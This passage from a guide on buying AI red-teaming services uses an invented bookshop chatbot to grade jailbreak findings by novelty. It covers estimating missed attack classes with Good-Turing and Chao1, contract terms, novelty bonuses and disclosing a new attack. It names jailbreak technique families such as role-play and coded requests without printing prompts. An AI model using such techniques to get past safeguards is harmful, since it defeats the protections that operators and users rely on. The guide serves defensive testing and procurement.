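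HiddenLayer also calls its technique the first of its kind "post-instruction hierarchy", meaning since developers began training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. This doesn't rule out earlier attacks that were just as universal. Five days after the announcement, in Sestito (2025), *Universal Bypass Discovery*, the company had softened "all" major models to "nearly all". The difference hardly matters to someone whose model is listed as vulnerable, but one resistant model would disprove a claim that an attack is universal.

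HiddenLayer and OpenAI both gain from announcing a discovery, because HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems and OpenAI was showing customers that it finds attacks early. They also have a good reason not to publish every detail of a working attack. But they can publish the success rate with each part of the prompt removed, or the share of attacks each defence stopped, without printing the prompt itself.

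### The 12 unmatched clusters

In the invented report, the bookshop's owner puts the 12 unmatched clusters through the tests.

| Deciding result | Clusters | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| With the unnecessary parts removed, a public technique remains | 3 | 2, reworded |
| An unfamiliar part does the work, but a filter for a known class stops it | 2 | 2, reworded |
| The same, and the vendor's records show that it changed the attack after refusals | 3 | 3, adapted |
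| Each part is public, but fails without the other | 2 | 4, new combination |
| No filter for a known class stops it | 2 | Candidates for 5, new class |

The three clusters in the first row are public techniques that the search missed, about as many as expected from the planted test. The five in the next two rows are unpublished variants, such as homemade codes, so no search could have found them.

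One of the two candidates is more convincing. It works on 26 of 30 novels, gets past the rule about rival shops, and also succeeds on an open model. A fix built from 50 of its variants stops 44 of another 50 variants but very few known techniques. The other candidate works on nine of the 30 novels and on no other model the owner tried. It could be a new class that happens to work on this chatbot, or it could work only because of how the owner worded the system prompt. The owner can find out by rewording the spoiler rule and running the attack again.

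For now, 36 of the vendor's 40 clusters use known techniques or variants of them, two are new combinations, and two may be new classes. The last two remain candidates even if they pass every test, because grade 5 is always provisional.

### Estimating what the vendor missed

The vendor stopped after 40 clusters, but another week of testing might have produced more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) offers a way to estimate how many more. Böhme was studying fuzzers, programs that find errors in software by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. He observed that a fuzzer's operator has the same problem as an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species have not yet been caught.

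If many species turn up only once or twice in a sample, the sample has probably missed others that are just as rare. Common species give little information about the missing ones, because almost any sample would include the common ones.

For the bookshop, each of the 150 distinct successful prompts is an insect and each cluster is a species. Ten clusters contain one prompt, and five contain two. The owner uses the 150 distinct prompts rather than all 400 successes because copies with different titles aren't separate discoveries, and counting them would make rare clusters look common.

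The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next distinct success will belong to a cluster nobody has seen yet:

U = f₁ ÷ n = 10 ÷ 150 ≈ 7%

where f₁ is the number of clusters seen once and n is the number of distinct successes. To see why this works, imagine taking out each of the 150 prompts in turn and comparing it with the other 149. Ten of them would have no companion in their cluster. So in 10 cases out of 150, the prompt taken out would have been of a kind missing from the rest.

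The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of clusters, including those that nobody has found. Here S is the number found and f₂ is the number seen twice:

total = S + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

The factor (n − 1) ÷ n is almost 1 here, so leaving it out gives 40 + 100 ÷ 10 = 50 clusters. The vendor would then have found at most about 80% of the kinds of attack its methods could reach. The ten missing clusters needn't be new classes, since most could be public techniques that the vendor didn't happen to use successfully.

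Both numbers are rough. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a study of how many theorems language models know, describes Good-Turing as unbiased but with extremely high variance. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n. For 150 prompts, that means a typical error of up to about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the 7% estimate itself. Chao1 is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. The estimated total would be about 55 if one of the clusters seen twice had appeared only once, and about 47 if one of those seen once had appeared twice.

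Chao1 is usually read as a minimum. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimators of this kind tended to be too low in earlier evaluations. But a single estimate can also be too high. Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image library for a week and counted the distinct paths it took through the code. After 12 hours, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, from which the formula gives a total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths.

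The formulas also assume that successes are independent and that the chance of each kind of success stays about the same throughout the test. A vendor that learns from refusals breaks these assumptions. If it spends Monday on role-play and finds on Tuesday that coded requests work better, successes with coded requests become much more likely from then on.

Many fuzzers learn in a similar way, by building on inputs that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that needed to run many times longer. If the vendor worked adaptively, the bookshop's 7% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

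One proposed safeguard is to wait until as many kinds have been seen twice as once, when the effect of learning should have faded. Attanayake and colleagues have outlined an experiment to test whether the estimates are reliable at that point. The bookshop's report doesn't meet this condition, because ten clusters were seen once and only five were seen twice.

Replay causes a different problem because, as Böhme points out, the estimates cover only what the tester is able to find, just as a net can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. Suppose a vendor replays a closed library of 40 techniques until nearly every one has succeeded several times. Among 150 distinct successes, one cluster appears once and ten appear twice. Good-Turing gives 1 ÷ 150, or 0.7%, and Chao1 gives 40 + 1 ÷ 20, or practically 40.

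The vendor could truthfully say that its testing was almost complete, but only for its own library. Both numbers become more reassuring as the vendor keeps replaying the same prompts, although the buyer learns nothing more about other attacks.

A vendor could produce this result on purpose. In the bookshop's report, it would need only one successful rewording for each of the ten clusters that appear once. The report would then have 160 distinct prompts, with no cluster appearing once and 15 appearing twice. The ten added prompts would contain no new idea, but they would lower the estimated chance of finding something new from 7% to zero and the estimated total from 50 clusters to 40. Before using either formula, the owner should check the vendor's full log for late rewordings of rare attacks and find out which prompts came from a fixed library.

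## Writing novelty into the contract and the report

The bookshop's owner paid for 400 findings and then had to work out which were new. A vendor can record where each prompt came from while it works, but a buyer has to reconstruct this afterwards, so it is easier to require the record in the contract.

### OWASP's advice to buyers

In February, OWASP (2026) published a guide to help buyers choose red-teaming vendors and tools and avoid what it calls "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security, the guide's good signs include custom testing that produces novel findings, reproducible tests, and reports that explain what a failure would mean for the business. Its bad signs include stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work, vague claims of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can trace to a method.

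These signs can help a buyer choose a vendor, but "novel finding" is too vague a term for a contract.

The German testing firm usd reviews OWASP's guide in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It calls the guide solid, but quite general in places and heavily focused on automated tools. The firm thinks tools do valuable groundwork but can't yet replace experienced people who devise attacks for a particular system. It also finds the guide's division between simple and advanced systems too broad, since a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software.

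usd sells tests by human experts, so it gains if buyers distrust tools. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues does support its argument, because people there found attacks that an automated search had missed.

### Terms to agree before the test

The draft clauses below would suit a small engagement like the bookshop's. The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

| Subject | Draft clause |
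|---|---|
| Budgets | The vendor will spend up to 10 staff hours replaying known attacks and at least 100 developing or adapting attacks for the buyer's system. It will report the two separately. |
| Sources | For each technique, the vendor will name the earliest public source it can find and the date of publication. If it finds none, it will list where it looked. |
| Grades | The vendor will propose a novelty grade for each cluster and give its reasons. A reviewer whom both sides accept will settle disagreements. |
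| Effort | The vendor will hand over complete logs, including failed attempts, and state the hours it spent and anything in scope that it didn't test. |
| Urgent findings | The vendor will report any attack that could cause serious harm within one working day, whether the attack is old or new. |
| Retests | After each fix, the vendor will try the original attack and 20 variants that the buyer hasn't seen, at an agreed number of tries. |
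| New attacks | The vendor will not publish an unpublished attack, or use it for other clients, before a date that both sides agree. |

The second budget has to cover adapting old techniques as well as inventing new ones, since most successes in published research come from adaptation. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a separate online guide, recommends a similar sequence in which testers start with a base set of attacks from a public repository or tool, then tailor them to the system. It describes this tailoring as a creative process.

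The clause on grades works only if the contract also records what the two sides count as one technique.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends agreeing on minimum coverage before the test and treating gaps in coverage as findings. It also recommends reporting how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

The retest should use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system. The buyer should also agree on the retest's price at the start, because only the original vendor will have the unseen variants by the time a repair is ready.

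### The results on one page

Under these terms, the bookshop's vendor would have reported its results by grade, as in the invented table below. The last column shows the number of clusters that still worked, either as sent or reworded, when the owner retested all 40 on the current chatbot.

| Grade | Clusters | Successes | Clusters that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied prompt | 11 | 170 | 4 |
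| 2. Reworded prompt | 18 | 157 | 6 |
| 3. Known technique adapted to the chatbot | 7 | 54 | 3 |
| 4. New combination | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 5. New attack class (candidates) | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **400** | **16** |

The same page should show the work behind these results.

| | Replay | Developing and adapting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 8 | 112 |
| Attempts | 3,800 | 1,200 |
| Successes | 300 | 100 |
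| Attack success rate | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Clusters | 24 | 16 |
| Clusters in grades 3 to 5 | 0 | 11 |

The original report gave one attack success rate, 8%. All 11 clusters in the higher grades came from the 112 hours, but the owner couldn't have guessed this even from separate rates for the two kinds of work, because those rates are so similar. The clusters took about ten hours each to find, which the owner can compare with the next vendor's quote.

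Three of the public attacks still work exactly as published. The report should list them above the table, because a reader looking for discoveries might skip the first two rows, where they appear. All of the bookshop's findings involve the same harm, a leaked ending, but a buyer whose chatbot can also issue refunds would need a severity column.

### Paying for each new finding

Suppose a contract pays $1,000 for every new finding. In Gray Swan AI's agent competition, 63 near-copies of the simulation attack worked in 21 scenarios, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) treats them as one template. If the attack had been new, the contract would have paid $1,000 if the vendor counted techniques, $21,000 if it counted scenarios, or $63,000 if it counted prompts.

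Software companies that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws already have this problem. Herr, Schneier and Morris note in *Taking Stock* (2017) that people sometimes submit the same flaw repeatedly under several aliases.

A vendor can also relabel an old technique, for example by calling role-play "identity displacement", and truthfully say that a search for the new name finds nothing. Paying for novelty gives the vendor a reason to search badly, since every public source it finds costs it money. If the contract includes a novelty bonus, someone other than the vendor should check the sources, and the buyer should pay only after ablation has shown which part of the attack works.

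Even a carefully checked bonus affects how testers spend their time. At $5,000 for each cluster in grades 4 and 5, the bookshop's vendor would have earned an extra $20,000, or nearly $180 for each of the 112 hours. It would have earned nothing extra for finding that an old role-play prompt still works or working out how many rules it can get past.

That neglect could be a mistake. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would find the flaw before the company's own experts could find and fix it. That chance is high for a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website. The OWASP AI Exchange likewise tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set.

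Paying for the hours in both budgets is safer. A buyer who still wants to offer a bonus can pay it for attacks of any grade, based on the harm an attack could do and whether it works on the current system.

### When the vendor finds nothing new

A report with no clusters in grades 4 and 5 may mean that the system is strong or that the vendor searched badly. For example, a vendor that sends only single messages will miss attacks that take several turns. CSET makes a similar point about a team hired to test a bank's security. Lockpicks are useful for testing the building but could look suspicious if the team is trying to deceive the staff. If the team's methods don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

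The hours give a rough limit on what a fruitless search can show. If a vendor's methods would turn up new clusters at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is

λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

After 112 hours without a new cluster, the rate could still be as high as one every 37 hours. After eight hours without one, it could be as high as one every 2 hours 40 minutes, so finding none in a short test is very weak evidence that new clusters are rare.

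The steady rate is a simplification, because new techniques probably become harder to find once testers have used up the easy ones. Dziemian reports that participants in the agent competition kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate for three weeks, but that rate includes many successful attacks that used the same technique.

A buyer can test how well a vendor searches by planting a weakness. The bookshop's owner could give the vendor a second copy of the chatbot with a deliberate gap in its spoiler rule, without saying where the gap is. If the vendor misses it, its failure to find anything in the real chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot is secure.

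The contract shouldn't penalise a vendor for finding nothing new after a well-documented search. Otherwise the vendor has a reason to fill the report with old role-play jailbreaks relabelled as new.

### Keeping attack libraries private

Vendors have fair reasons to keep their attack libraries private. Once prompts circulate, developers can train models on them, competitors can copy them, and some people will use them to do harm. But a buyer has to reproduce an attack to fix it, so the vendor should hand over at least one working example of every technique that succeeded against the buyer's system.

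For the rest of the library, an independent reviewer bound to secrecy can tell the buyer what share of the techniques is public and how old they are, without passing on any prompts. The reviewer shouldn't sell a rival product, since competitors would benefit from seeing the library.

The reviewer can check a large library by sampling it, provided the reviewer chooses the sample. If 85 of 100 randomly chosen prompts use public techniques, the share in the whole library is probably between about 78% and 92%. The vendor could still omit its oldest prompts from the library, so the reviewer should also check that the library contains the prompts in the buyer's logs.

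Another compromise is to withhold part of a test set. Gray Swan AI gives AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open models, but holds back some of its competition data to keep the benchmark useful for later tests. The bookshop's vendor could do the same with the variants it will use in the retest. The owner would have to trust that these are as strong as the ones already shared, or ask the reviewer to confirm it. After the retest, the vendor can hand them over and write new ones for the next round.

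Buyers also have secrets to protect. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's guide tells them to expect specific answers about how long a vendor keeps their data, who can see it and whether outside model providers receive it. If the vendor rents its attacker model from another company, that company may receive confidential output from the buyer's system, along with the attacks that produced it.

### What to do with a new attack

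The bookshop's stronger grade 5 candidate also works on an open model, so it probably threatens other chatbots, which the owner's filter doesn't protect. The owner should report it to the developers of both models. They will need the prompt, the model version and settings, the number of tries and successes, and the ablation results.

The contract should specify who sends this report and when, because a vendor might prefer to save a discovery for a public announcement. While the developers work on a fix, only people who need the exact prompt should have it, and everyone else can read a description of the technique. The owner also adds the attack and its variants to its private regression tests, though each run sends them to whichever company hosts the model.

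Keeping an attack secret doesn't stop other people from finding it. Two studies of ordinary software flaws offer a rough comparison, though neither covers jailbreaks.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined 207 working attacks that a private research group had collected over 14 years, along with the flaws behind them. In a typical year, others found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

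Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that the study counted only flaws that became public. Critics of secret stockpiles worry more about governments and criminals who find the same flaws and also keep them secret, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher than 5.7%. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been ideal, and says the results apply only to similar data.

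Herr and colleagues looked instead for flaws that two different parties had reported to the software's maker. Of 2,679 serious flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, which had just 57 flaws in the sample.

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The first version put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version wrongly included duplicates generated by Google's automated testing and repeated reports from the same person. A buyer who counts a vendor's findings can easily make the same mistake.

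The corrected figures may be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, but for the same reason the study could observe few later ones. It also covered only the more serious flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, found duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. The figures may also overstate independent discovery, because some finders may have followed public clues about where to look.

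To see what such rates could mean for the bookshop, suppose they applied to its four clusters in grades 4 and 5, and that others would find each one independently. If r is the yearly rate for one cluster, the chance that someone else finds at least one of the four within a year is

1 − (1 − r)^4

This gives 21% at RAND's rate of 5.7% and 63% at Android's rate of 21.9%.

Jailbreaks may resurface faster than software flaws because people can write them without programming skills and many wordings can exploit the same weakness. A developer might replace the model before anyone else finds the attack, but the owner can't count on that and should start on a fix straight away.
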